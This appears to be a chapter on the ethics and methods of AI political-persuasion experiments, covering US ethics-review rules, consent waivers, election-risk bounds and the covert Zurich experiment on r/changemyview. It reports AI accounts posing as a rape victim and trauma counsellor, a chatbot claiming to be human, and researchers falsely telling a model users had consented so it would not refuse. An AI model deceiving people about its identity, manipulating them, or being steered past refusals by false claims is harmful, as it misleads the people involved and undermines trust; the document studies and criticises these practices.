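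In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) make the related criticism that randomised trials treat persuasion as an individual's reaction to a single stimulus and neglect how people understand the chatbot and relate to it. In transcripts from an experiment on conspiracy theories, they found participants who dismissed the AI as gullible or naive, including one who said it took anything written down as the truth.

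This is a good reason to read transcripts, and it could explain why an effect is smaller in one group than in another. It doesn't undermine the average effect from a trial, because the people who dismissed the AI are part of that average. Wardle and colleagues also point out that every conversation with a chatbot is different, so researchers can't control exactly what participants read. A randomized trial can still measure the effect of talking to a chatbot with a particular prompt, just as it can measure the effect of psychotherapy although no two sessions are the same. Wardle and colleagues accept that trials remain essential and argue that researchers also need other methods.

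The objection about platforms is strongest on exposure. States United's *AI and Elections*, citing Pew Research Center, reports that the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from a third in 2024 to about half in June 2026. In the October survey described earlier, 8% of adults, or about 21 million people, were using them for election information. If a change to a chatbot's defaults shifted these people's preferences by half a percentage point towards one party, the shift would amount to about 104,000 people, almost twice Chen's 57,000, from an effect one-tenth as large. The company wouldn't have to buy advertisements, and its rivals might not notice.

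*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* also warns that a malicious actor could gain mass influence by taking control of AI systems that people already rely on for political information. Chen's low estimate is for a campaign that has to advertise for every conversation, so it gives little reassurance about the company that owns the chatbot.

However, this calculation depends on the effect per person, and the half a point was invented. If the true effect were zero, the number of users wouldn't matter. A company could measure the effect in a trial by giving a random half of consenting users one default and the rest another, then asking both groups about their preferences. Outside researchers can rarely run such a trial without the company's help.

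A trial that compares individual users would miss effects that also reach the control group, however large they are. If candidates rewrite their websites to suit chatbots, or journalists start using chatbots to decide which stories to cover, voters who have never opened ChatGPT will be affected. A company could measure effects that stay within a region, such as those on local news, by introducing a new default in some regions before others. For effects that cover a whole country at once, researchers have to rely on comparisons over time or between countries, which are subject to confounding.

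## What ethics review requires of persuasion experiments

A company that gave a random half of its users a different political default would be running an experiment on people. University researchers doing the same would normally need an ethics committee to review and approve their plan first. In the United States this committee is called an institutional review board (IRB).

The main American rules are in the Common Rule, a federal regulation from 1991. Researchers have had to follow its current version since January 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). An institutional review board (IRB) has at least five members, including a scientist, someone whose main concerns are not scientific, and someone with no other tie to the institution. It can approve a study, require changes or reject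 it.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes the wording. According to HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), the board can approve a study only if:

- the researchers minimise risks to participants, using procedures consistent with sound research design;
- the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge;
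- the selection of participants is fair, and people who are vulnerable to coercion or undue influence have extra safeguards;
- participants give informed consent, unless the board waives it;
- the researchers protect privacy and, where appropriate, monitor the data to keep participants safe.

To give informed consent, people normally need to know the study's purpose, length and procedures, any foreseeable risks, and that they can stop at any time. Researchers often withhold some of this information in persuasion experiments, because participants who know what the AI is meant to do may react differently. The rules on deception and debriefing therefore matter more in these experiments than in an ordinary survey.

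### What approval does and doesn't establish

Statistics matter ethically because ethics review requires a sound design. If attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 points, a simple comparison with 50 people in each group can reliably detect only effects of about 14 points or more. A committee could reasonably object to using this design to look for a two-point effect, because it would expose 100 people to whatever risk there is and we would learn almost nothing.

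An institutional review board (IRB) reviews a study's plan before there are any results and doesn't check the analysis, so its approval doesn't establish that the findings are correct. The board must include a scientist, but that scientist may know nothing about attrition or regression to the mean. For many low-risk studies, one experienced member can approve the plan alone.

A study can have a valid design and still be unethical. Suppose researchers told a random half of a town's voters that the election was a day later than it was. Comparing the two halves' turnout would give an excellent estimate of how much the false date reduced voting, but no ethics committee should allow the study. The trial could still satisfy all the principles in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, because they concern the credibility of a trial's evidence.

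Most persuasion experiments probably count as "minimal risk", which means that the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than in daily life, where people often encounter misleading political arguments. But an AI can make dozens of claims in 15 minutes, and some will be false. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A participant could therefore leave with several false beliefs without suspecting it, and an ethics committee should count that among the risks.

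The Common Rule tells IRBs to ignore another kind of risk, the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from a study, such as effects on public policy. If a study finds the prompt that gets the most people to sign a petition, the IRB should not count a foreign government's possible use of that prompt as a risk of the research. It may, however, count the importance of the knowledge as a reason to approve the study.

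There is a decent argument for this instruction, even though it seems lopsided. IRB members have no special ability to predict how society will use a finding, and a board that could reject studies for their political consequences might block research on any awkward subject. The instruction applies only to the board, so researchers and funders can still consider misuse and decide not to publish a prompt or a dataset.

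### The exemption for benign interventions

Many persuasion experiments in the United States don't need full review. The Common Rule exempts "benign behavioral interventions" on adults who agree in advance to take part and whose answers the researchers collect in speech, writing or recordings. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive. It must also be unlikely to have a significant lasting adverse impact, and the researchers must have no reason to think that people will find it offensive or embarrassing. The study must also meet privacy conditions, which it can do by recording answers in a way that doesn't readily identify anyone.

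One example in HHS's text is having people decide how to split a small amount of cash with someone else. That is very similar to the British experiment in which people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

Persuasion fits the condition about lasting impact less easily, because a persuader usually hopes the effect will last. A lasting change of mind about college fees is hardly adverse, but it would be much harder to say this of an experiment in which an AI persuades people to believe a conspiracy theory.

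In July 2017 a federal advisory committee issued nonbinding guidance on how to apply the exemption (HHS, 2017). The committee took "brief" to mean that the intervention lasts a few minutes to a few hours on a single day, but it set no such limit on data collection. A 15-minute conversation followed by a survey five weeks later could therefore qualify, but ten minutes of conversation every day for a month could not. The committee considered playing music to nursing home patients every night for two weeks to be benign but not brief.

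Researchers can still run a month-long study if an IRB approves it. But the exemption makes single conversations a little easier to study, and researchers already know much less about the effects of repeated ones.

If researchers deceive people about the nature or purposes of the research, the exemption also requires that those people agreed in advance, knowing that they would be unaware of its nature or purposes or misled about them. In one example that the advisory committee considered exempt, restaurant customers agree to fill in a survey after their meal, knowing that the researchers will reveal some aspects of the study only afterwards. The customers don't know that the study concerns tipping, or that chance decides whether they see a suggested tip.

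Participants' agreement in advance isn't always enough to make a study exempt. The committee also imagined a study in which students use a simulated dating app and a member of the research team rejects every one of them. The students know that the researchers are withholding something, but many would still feel humiliated by both the rejection and the debriefing. The committee concluded that this study would not be exempt.

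### A chatbot that claimed to be human

Yale University's committee deemed the research by Chen and colleagues exempt, although the chatbot in one group claimed to be human. The first page of their manuscript gives the decision but not the reasons for it.

If Yale relied on the exemption for benign interventions, two explanations could reconcile its decision with the condition on deception. Participants may have agreed beforehand that the researchers could mislead them, or the committee may have thought that a chat partner's identity isn't part of the "nature or purposes" of the research. That reading would be hard to defend for a study of whether AI can persuade people.

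Participants might also be embarrassed. Chen's team told the chatbot to build rapport through vulnerability and to acknowledge people's emotions, so someone who confided in what they took to be a person might feel foolish when they learned it wasn't. But the median participant typed only about 99 words to the chatbot, so most probably didn't confide much.

The experiment's results give future researchers a reason to avoid this deception. On a five-point scale, the chatbots raised support for immigrants' access to public benefits by 0.363 points on average. Claiming to be human changed the effect by 0.00 points, with a standard error of 0.033. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.065 to 0.065, so the lie is unlikely to have changed the effect by more than about 18% in either direction. Researchers measuring a similar chatbot's effect can probably tell participants that they are talking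 to a chatbot without changing the result much.

### Studies without consent

The previous section described a trial in which a campaign's AI texts a random half of a voter list and researchers measure the outcome for the whole list. The exemption for benign interventions wouldn't cover this trial, because the voters haven't agreed to take part. The advisory committee reached the same conclusion about a study in which researchers change the timing of a pedestrian crossing and film the people who use it.

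An IRB can waive consent if it finds that:

1. the research involves no more than minimal risk;
2. the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver;
3. if they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably do the research with anonymous information instead;
4. the waiver will not harm participants' rights and welfare;
5. whenever appropriate, participants will receive further relevant information afterwards.

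The texting trial might meet most of these conditions. Voters receive campaign texts anyway, so the added risk is small. Asking for permission first would limit the trial mostly to people who answer messages from strangers, and about 99% of the people in the trial don't. The researchers would also need names to match the list with turnout records.

The condition about rights is harder to judge. A voter might accept campaign texts as part of an election but object to a university studying her reaction to them. Debriefing is also difficult, because telling a million voters before election day that an AI had tried to persuade them would be a second political message, which could easily have a larger effect than the first. Waiting until after the election avoids this problem, but voters would then learn about the persuasion attempt only after they had voted.

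An IRB can also alter consent instead of waiving it, for example by letting researchers leave out the study's purpose. This might be the better choice for the design that randomly assigns an agent to each voter who replies. Voters could agree to "a study of text conversations about the election" before the conversation begins. Some would stop replying at that point, so the result would describe fewer of the people a campaign talks to.

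### Britain, Sweden and the European Union

Britain has no equivalent of the Common Rule for social science, and universities, research funders and other institutions set their own requirements. These are the arrangements for three of the studies described earlier:

| Study | Who reviewed it | What participants did not learn at first |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Yale's committee, which deemed it exempt | That the "human" in one group was a chatbot |
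| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | A departmental committee at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute's Research Assurance Board | Whether their partner was a human or an AI |
| *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* | The UK AI Security Institute's Research Assurance Board | That the AI wanted to persuade them, which it had instructions not to reveal |

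Withholding a partner's identity is milder than lying about it, and Hackenburg's team had a good reason to withhold it. The team was comparing humans with AI, and participants who knew which one they were talking to might have reacted to the label. The team also didn't ask participants to guess, because most of them took part in several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones.

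Four of the five researchers on the petition study were affiliated with the institute whose board approved it. American universities also review their own researchers' work, but the Common Rule requires each review board to include at least one member from outside the institution and bars members from reviewing studies in which they have a conflicting interest. These safeguards would make sense for any organisation that reviews its own experiments.

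Sweden's Ethical Review Act of 2003 assigns ethics review to a national authority instead of to each university. The act covers, among other things, research that uses a method intended to affect participants physically or psychologically. Read literally, that includes almost any persuasion experiment, even short, harmless ones that American researchers could treat as exempt.

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems, not experiments on people, but it could still affect a study. Its ban on harmful manipulation covers subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

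The words "would not otherwise have taken" make this partly a causal claim, and a randomised experiment can test that part. The experiment can show that an AI changed some people's decisions, but not which people's. It doesn't show whether the AI impaired their judgement, because an accurate and relevant argument also changes people's decisions.

The Act doesn't apply to AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A study that uses the ordinary commercial version of ChatGPT doesn't clearly fit either exclusion. This hardly matters for most experiments, because a volunteer who discusses a tax for fifteen minutes is very unlikely to suffer significant harm.

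### Who doesn't need permission

The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. A company that tests its own chatbot with its own money is normally not covered. Chen's study also had private funding, from the foundation Open Philanthropy, but Yale's committee still reviewed it.

The Common Rule leaves another gap because it defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A company that compares two political defaults only to choose one for its product could argue that it isn't doing research. That argument would be weaker if the company planned to publish the comparison for others to learn from, even though its users' experience would be the same. The definition therefore gives companies a small reason not to publish their results.

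Political campaigns don't need approval from an ethics committee. Vector Political could send 3 million texts without it, but a university researcher who wanted to randomise those texts and measure their effect would need it. The difference makes some sense, because researchers have duties that campaigns don't. But as a result, the persuasion most likely to affect an election gets no ethics review, while a study that could measure how well it works may wait months for approval.

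People who study existing records also have more freedom. The Common Rule exempts research on identifiable private information that is publicly available, and it doesn't cover data that don't identify anyone. A researcher could usually analyse old forum debates without asking the people who wrote them. The Congressional Research Service asks whether the protections are sufficient when researchers use identifiable private information to develop AI. It also notes that AI is making it easier to identify people from supposedly anonymous records.

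### How consent and disclosure change the result

Requiring consent limits a study to willing people, but researchers can learn something about this selection by varying the invitation. Suppose they invite a random half of a panel to "a study about politics" and the other half to "a study about online conversations". If more of the people who accept the first invitation follow politics closely, but the AI's effect is the same in both groups, that kind of selection probably matters little. The comparison still leaves out everyone who would refuse both invitations.

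The rules also exclude some of the people who may be most at risk. The American exemption covers only adults, and the advisory committee added that participants must be capable of deciding to take part. People with dementia may be unusually easy for a chatbot to manipulate, but exempt research can't include those who lack that capacity. It is right to protect them, but an average effect from such studies therefore can't show that a chatbot is safe for them.

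Disclosing a persuasion study's purpose can change the effect it measures. A consent form that explained the purpose in full would act much like the warnings that Orchinik and Rand tested, so the study would measure how much an AI persuades people who are on their guard. That estimate would be right for a campaign that openly labels its chatbot as its own, but too low for a covert campaign.

### How debriefing changes a follow-up

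Debriefing may undo part of the effect that a follow-up survey is meant to measure. Suppose a conversation moves people by 10 points, and half of that would remain a month later without a debriefing. If a debriefing right after the conversation removes 4 points, and half of the other 6 remain a month later, the follow-up will find an effect of 3 points. A reader might conclude that 70% of the persuasion faded on its own, when only 50% would have faded without the debriefing.

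Researchers could separate the two by giving a random half of participants the full debriefing immediately and the rest after the follow-up. Leaving the second group uninformed for a month may be acceptable if the AI argued for one side of an ordinary policy debate, but not if it told people to stop taking a medicine.

A general debriefing may also correct very little. In Hackenburg's studies, the ordinary AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and no two conversations were the same. Participants can't learn which claims were false from a message that the AI "may have said things that were inaccurate". The team used software to extract and check claims, so a future study could send each participant a list of the false ones they had read, after someone confirmed the software's results.

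In the experiment reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, the researchers debriefed all participants, who by then might already have signed a real petition. The signatures went to outside websites, and the researchers did not store the names or email addresses. This protected participants' privacy, but it also meant that the researchers couldn't use their own records to withdraw a signature for someone who changed their mind after the debriefing, or check later whether people had entered real names.

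A debriefing can also affect the next study. The two petition experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. If nobody took part twice in the same experiment, about 3,200 people were in both, roughly a third of the second sample. The researchers had told these people what the first experiment was about some six months earlier. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair, but the second experiment's average effect comes partly from people who had reason to be suspicious. Comparing them with the newcomers would show whether the debriefing made a difference.

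### Transcripts that nobody else can read

Hackenburg's team published 24 example transcripts from its 18,978 conversations. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't allow researchers to share the others because transcripts often contain personal data, and because someone could use transcripts labelled with how much each participant's views changed to train more persuasive models. The second risk is the kind of long-range effect that an American IRB should leave out of its decision.

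Without the transcripts, outsiders can check some findings more fully than others. The team published the data needed to reproduce its results, so anyone can recalculate the AI's 5.9-point lead over professional canvassers, which comes from people's attitude scores. The data also include measures the team computed from the transcripts. Outsiders can use these to repeat the analysis of how the number of claims relates to persuasion, but they can't recount the claims or see whether the software mistook opinions for facts. They could test a new explanation, such as that the AI was more polite, only if the team had already measured politeness.

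Outside checks are worth having even when researchers are careful. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence that about a quarter of articles in fields that require data and code sharing contain non-trivial coding errors. As a compromise, the institute could let approved researchers read the transcripts on its own computers without taking copies. They could draw a random sample of a few hundred conversations, count the claims themselves and publish only the totals.

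### Harm to people outside the study

Under the Common Rule's approval criteria, a review board weighs risks to "subjects", meaning the people in the study. The board must also have a procedure for reporting unanticipated problems that involve risks to subjects "or others", but the duty to report begins only once something has gone wrong. An experiment that changed who won an election would affect millions of people who had never heard of it, and the criteria don't clearly require a board to consider that risk before approving the study.

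The American Political Science Association went further in 2020, when it adopted the principle that researchers should consider a study's wider social effects as well as its effects on participants. It also said that researchers should generally not compromise the integrity of political processes for research without the consent of the people directly involved.

The petition experiments show that a study can have small but real political effects. About 80% of the responses came from people who had talked to a persuasive AI. Multiplying their number in each experiment by that experiment's effect on signing gives roughly 6,400 × 0.128 + 7,960 × 0.197, or about 2,400 extra signatures across ten petitions. An average of 240 more signatures per petition is unlikely to change a government's policy on child poverty, but people who disagreed with the petitions had no say in the experiments.

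The political scientist Tara Slough has proposed that researchers planning an election experiment first work out the largest effect it could have on the result and compare that with the expected margin of victory. They should go ahead only if the experiment could not plausibly change the winner.

In the trial from the previous section, 1,600 people who reply to a campaign's text get the persuasive agent and another 1,600 get one that gives only practical information. A person who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains one. If all 1,600 people in the persuasive group lived in one district and all of them switched, the margin would change by 3,200 votes, so the trial would fail the test in a district where the expected margin is 3,000.

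The likely effect is far smaller. With an average effect of 5 percentage points, about 80 people would change their minds and the margin would shift by about 160 votes. But the researchers don't know the effect before they run the trial, and the district's other voters haven't agreed to the risk, so it makes sense to plan for the worst case.

The easiest solution is to spread the trial across 20 similar districts. Only 80 people in each would then get the persuasive agent, so the margin in any one district could change by at most 160 votes. This bound assumes that participants don't influence anybody else. If each of them also won over one other voter, the bound would double to 320, still far below 3,000.

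The appropriate comparison also depends on what the campaign would have done without the researchers. If it would have used the persuasive agent with everyone who replied, the experiment withholds the agent from half of them, and the candidate could lose votes as a result. The bound is the same size, but here the research could harm the campaign that agreed to help.

Meeting this test can make a result less useful. Researchers who can't spread a trial thinly enough may have to avoid close races, where campaigns spend the most and voters keep hearing from both sides. An AI agent might have much less effect on those voters than on people in a safe district who have barely heard of the candidates. A trial that left out the close races couldn't detect that difference.

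## Covert field experiments and the r/changemyview case

Ethics committees normally want people to know they are in a study, but this knowledge can change how they behave. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) notes that researchers told the paid participants in the *Nature* and *Science* experiments in advance that they would be talking to an AI. Someone who is paid to read an AI's arguments probably reads them more carefully than someone who comes across them by chance, which would make the measured effect too large. But people who know they are talking to an AI may be more sceptical, which would make it too small.

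A covert field experiment avoids both problems by studying people in their ordinary surroundings without telling them, but this denies them the chance to refuse. The best-known example in AI persuasion took place on r/changemyview, the Reddit forum whose archived threads OpenAI had used to test its models.

### What the Zurich researchers did

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies on the forum, which had almost 4 million users. They described the results in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, which they released without their names. The procedure had four steps:

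1. Software selected new posts that a model could answer without knowing about anything after 2023.
2. It randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply.
3. AI models wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model chose the best one in a knockout tournament.
4. A researcher checked the winning reply, and one of the team's accounts posted it after a random delay, typically of about 15 minutes.

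The models wrote generic replies from the post alone. For personalised replies, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the person's last 100 posts and comments. The "community-aligned" replies came from a version of GPT-4o the team had fine-tuned on comments that earned a delta, the award a poster gives to a reply that changes their view.

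The accounts also used invented identities. CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), the forum moderators' announcement revealing the experiment, lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Another account claimed to have been a surrogate mother while arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

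### From 7.7% to 18%

The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, or 7.7 deltas per 100 comments. The extended abstract gives higher success rates, of 16.8% for generic replies, 18.0% for personalised ones and 9.0% for community-aligned ones. The difference comes mostly from the denominator:

| What counts as one attempt | Attempts | Deltas | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
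| Each AI comment | 1,783 | 137 | 7.7% |
| Each post that the AI replied to | 1,061 | at most 137 | at most 12.9% |
| Each of those posts that nobody later deleted | 478 | about 70 | about 14.6% |

The abstract's success rates are per post. The accounts wrote about 1.7 comments per post, presumably because they often continued a conversation after their first reply. If an account wrote three comments under a post and only the last earned a delta, that counts as one success in three comments but one success in one post.

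The team also discarded every post that was later deleted. The abstract gives only rates, so the 70 deltas in the last row are an estimate that assumes the three groups were equally large. Their average rate would then be 14.6%, and 14.6% of 478 is 70. The other 67 or so deltas must have come from deleted posts, from conversations that earned more than one, or from comments posted after the team wrote the abstract, when the experiment was still running.

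A newspaper could accurately report either 7.7% or 18%, as long as it said what it was a percentage of. The 18% figure also applies only to the most successful of the three kinds of reply.

### Which comparisons were randomised

The experiment randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of AI reply, but with about 159 posts in each group, comparisons between the three kinds are imprecise. Personalised replies did 1.2 percentage points better than generic ones, with a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to 10. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence that guessing people's personal traits made the AI more persuasive, although The Decoder reported in a subheading that personalised AI had the highest persuasive power.

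Generic replies did 7.8 points better than community-aligned ones, with an interval of about 0.5 to 15 points. Even if the difference is real, we can't attribute it to the forum's writing style, because the generic replies came from a mix of three models and the community-aligned ones came only from GPT-4o.

The deleted posts are a serious problem for these comparisons. The team lost 583 of its 1,061 posts (55%), whereas Hackenburg's experiments lost at most 5% of their participants. If, for example, 50% of the posts with generic replies survived and 40% of those with community-aligned replies did, calculating Lee bounds would mean removing a fifth of the surviving generic posts. Since only 17% of those posts earned a delta, their adjusted success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 21%. The abstract doesn't report deletions by group, so readers can't tell how large this problem was.

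The best-known finding, that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people, comes from a comparison that was not randomised. The human success rate of 2.7% comes from the forum's ordinary users, who chose which posts to answer, when to answer them and how much effort to put in. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) notes that some of these users may have been using AI.

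Another problem is that the human success rate weights every comment equally, while the AI rate weights every post equally. Suppose one post gets five human replies and another gets 95, and each poster awards one delta. The human success rate is 2 out of 100, or 2%. An AI exactly as persuasive as the average person that replies to both posts would have about a 1 in 5 chance of a delta on the quiet post and 1 in 95 on the busy one. Those chances average 10.5%, so the AI would look about five times as persuasive as people.

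We don't know how much of the AI's lead this weighting problem explains, because that depends on how deltas were distributed between busy and quiet posts. The researchers sensibly checked that their results held when they controlled for how quickly each comment appeared, since early replies earn more deltas. Comparing the AI's reply with human replies to the same post would also have removed the weighting problem.

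A better experiment would have left a random half of the posts without an AI reply, which would also have halved the deception. The team could then have tested whether more posters changed their minds when the AI took part, or whether the AI merely received deltas that would otherwise have gone to people.

The invented identities also make the result harder to interpret. A person who has never worked with trauma victims can't honestly claim to have done so, but the AI could make up such experience, and this may explain some of its success. The experiment can't separate this effect from the quality of the arguments, because the team didn't randomise whether the AI could invent a past.

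Finally, the abstract says that users never raised concerns that the comments might be AI-written, and suggests that AI botnets could blend into online communities. The AI may well have fooled users, but the platform detected most of the accounts. *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, by Ho, reports that 21 of the researchers' original 34 accounts were shadow-banned within two weeks, which hid their posts from other users. Reddit told Research Live, for *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, that it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers revealed them.

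### What a delta measures

A delta has advantages as an outcome. The posters were unpaid and did not know anyone was studying them, so they had no reason to please a researcher.

A poster can award a delta for a small change of view. The abstract includes a discussion between humans in which a poster argues that teachers of in-demand subjects should earn more. The poster awards a delta to a reply that raises factors they had ignored, but they could still want to pay physics teachers more. Their view might have moved by two points on a 100-point scale, or by 50. The team also didn't measure views again later, so nobody knows whether posters still held their new views a week afterwards.

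The posters also chose the subjects, which ranged from pit bulls to living with one's parents. A political campaign has to persuade people who didn't ask to be persuaded, on a subject it chooses, so the 18% figure is very weak evidence of how many voters an AI could win over.

### What the ethics committee advised

In April 2024 a faculty ethics committee at the University of Zurich reviewed the study as one of four in a project on using AI to reduce political polarisation. The university told Retraction Watch that the committee had considered the study "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and fully comply with the platform's rules (*AI-Reddit study leader gets warning*, 2025).

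The researchers told neither the moderators nor the users about the experiment until they had finished collecting data. They knowingly broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. In their message to the moderators, they apologised for this but said the subject's importance to society justified it.

The researchers could ignore the advice because the committee only makes recommendations. The university told 404 Media that the recommendations are not legally binding and that the researchers are responsible for their own projects (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). An American review board, by contrast, can reject a study that falls under the Common Rule. The extended abstract says that the committee "approved" the experiment, so a reader used to the American system would assume the committee could have stopped it.

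According to the moderators, the researchers also changed the study after the review, switching from the values-based arguments the committee had authorised to personalised and fine-tuned ones without consulting the committee again. If so, the committee never considered the risks of guessing strangers' ethnicity and politics from their posting histories.

404 Media published the team's instructions to the model that did the guessing. In them, the team falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, so it did not need to worry about ethics or privacy. The researchers may have included this claim to stop the model from refusing, but it is hard to reconcile with their statement that ethical conduct guided every decision.

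### The researchers' defence and the objections

The researchers argued that an experiment with consent can't show how people respond when they are unaware of an attempt to persuade them, as in a real covert campaign. This is a reasonable point about evidence, because what people know about the persuader affects how persuasive it is. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, a short warning made the AI less persuasive.

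They also thought the risks were low. People on the forum had asked for opposing arguments, a researcher had read every comment before it went up, and the accounts posted only about 10 to 15 times a day on a forum with about 7,000 posts. The team wrote in a comment, quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, that the potential benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks.

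After investigating the moderators' complaint, the university's committee called the risks minimal and the insights important, and concluded that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. The Atlantic's reporter, who read dozens of the comments, thought most seemed reasonable and genuine.

The moderators disagreed and said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They argued that people came to the forum to talk to other people, and that experiments on a community harm the community as well as its individual members. They also thought the study was unnecessary, because OpenAI had tested AI persuasion on archived threads without experimenting on anyone. Archived threads can't fully replace a live test, but that doesn't entitle researchers to run one without permission.

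Other researchers were harsher. Amy Bruckman, who has studied online communities for more than two decades, gave The Atlantic the quote it used as its headline. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, rejected the idea that deceiving people in online communities without their consent is low-risk, and said users' reactions showed that the deception had caused harm. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes Fiesler and Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, who asked whether people on the forum could still trust that they weren't talking to bots.

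The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) adds that the AI misrepresented the marginalised groups it impersonated. The Coalition also worries that companies will use such scandals as an excuse to restrict other researchers' access to data. In the Swiss press summary Synopsis, the ethicist Peter G. Kirchschläger says that scientific curiosity doesn't legitimise deceiving and manipulating people in a public space.

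One more argument about pit bulls probably harmed nobody, but a fabricated account of sexual abuse could harm real survivors, who may read it, reply to it and compare it with their own experience. The small number of comments, fifteen a day or about 0.2% of the forum's posts, is also less reassuring than the researchers suggested, because members who learn that some accounts were bots can't tell which other strangers to trust.

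The case for the study depended on the value of its findings, and the weak comparison with human commenters reduces that value considerably. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at the University of Oxford, told Ho that high social value can sometimes justify deception in research. Even by that standard, the researchers should have used a design that could establish their main claim and asked the moderators first.

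### How the case ended

The moderators revealed the experiment on 26 April 2025, after the university had formally warned the principal investigator. Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Lee didn't reply when Ho asked what the demands were.

Within days the researchers apologised and decided not to publish. Research Live reports that they also permanently stopped using the dataset. These decisions met the moderators' main request, but they also prevent outsiders from fixing the comparison with human commenters or checking how the deletions affected the results. In return for whatever risk the users took, the public got a short draft that was never peer reviewed.

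The university said it would investigate further, and that the committee intended to review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments. Neither the university nor Reddit seems to have said publicly how the investigation or the legal demands ended. No new review rules seem to have been published, so it is unclear whether a committee could now stop a similar study.

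### Facebook in 2012 and Montana in 2014

Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users for one week in 2012 and found that seeing more or less positive content very slightly changed what they posted. The study caused a scandal when it was published in 2014, because the users had agreed only to Facebook's general terms. Fiesler told The Atlantic that people had been upset about that study but that the Reddit experiment felt "a lot more personal". Facebook changed which real posts people saw, whereas the Zurich experiment involved lying to people in conversation.

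Facebook's experiment provided the stronger evidence of the two because its main claim rested on a comparison of users randomly assigned to either an altered feed or a comparison feed.

In October 2014, political scientists from Stanford University and Dartmouth College sent about 100,000 Montana voters a leaflet about candidates for the state's supreme court. The election was officially nonpartisan, but the leaflet placed the candidates on a political scale between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. It also carried Montana's state seal, which made it look official. The two universities apologised to voters.

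The leaflet could have changed who became a judge, which would have affected everyone in the state, including people who never received it. The Reddit experiment had no comparable effect on an institution, but it damaged trust even among people who had never talked to one of the bots.

### Asking a community first

Researchers can ask an online community for permission and then run an experiment there. A moderator of r/changemyview told Retraction Watch that the moderators are happy to help researchers, especially those who explain their plans in advance. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research recommends CivilServant as an example, a project that helps online communities run their own experiments. With its help, the forum r/science displayed its rules at the top of randomly chosen discussions and found that newcomers became more likely to follow them.

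Moderators can't consent on behalf of every member, so a persuasion experiment would need more than their approval. Suppose 2,000 members of a debate forum agree that some replies to their posts over the next six months may come from an AI, and that they will find out which ones at the end. Software then adds an AI reply to a random half of their posts. The members know roughly what the study involves, but not whether a particular reply came from a person.

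Only willing members would take part, and they might be more suspicious than usual. The researchers could check for added suspicion by comparing how often these members award deltas to human replies before and after joining the study. If the moderators refuse, the researchers would have to find another forum or build one.

### Changing what volunteers see

A browser extension can change what consenting people see on a website they already use. In the weeks before the 2024 American presidential election, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues recruited about 1,250 users of the social network X and used an extension to reorder their feeds. Seeing fewer hostile partisan posts made people feel slightly warmer towards the other party, and seeing more had the opposite effect. The volunteers knew they were in a study, but they were reading real posts in their own feeds.

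Platforms can run such trials on a larger scale. Before the 2020 American election, Meta and a group of academics gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. The feed considerably changed what people saw but had no detectable effect on their polarisation. An AI company or a campaign could work with researchers in the same way to run the trials of chatbot defaults and text messages described earlier.

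### Encouraging people to use a tool

When researchers can't control whether people do something, they can sometimes encourage a randomly chosen group to do it. In September 2020, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid a randomly chosen group of regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN instead. Watching CNN changed some of their attitudes and what they knew.

Researchers could pay a random half of a sample to ask a chatbot about the candidates on their ballot, and let them choose the questions. Suppose the payment raises the share who do this from 40% to 65% and moves the group's preferences by 0.5 points on average. The earlier calculation for non-compliance then gives an effect of 0.5/0.25 = 2 points on people who asked only because they were paid, provided the payment didn't also make people follow the election more closely.

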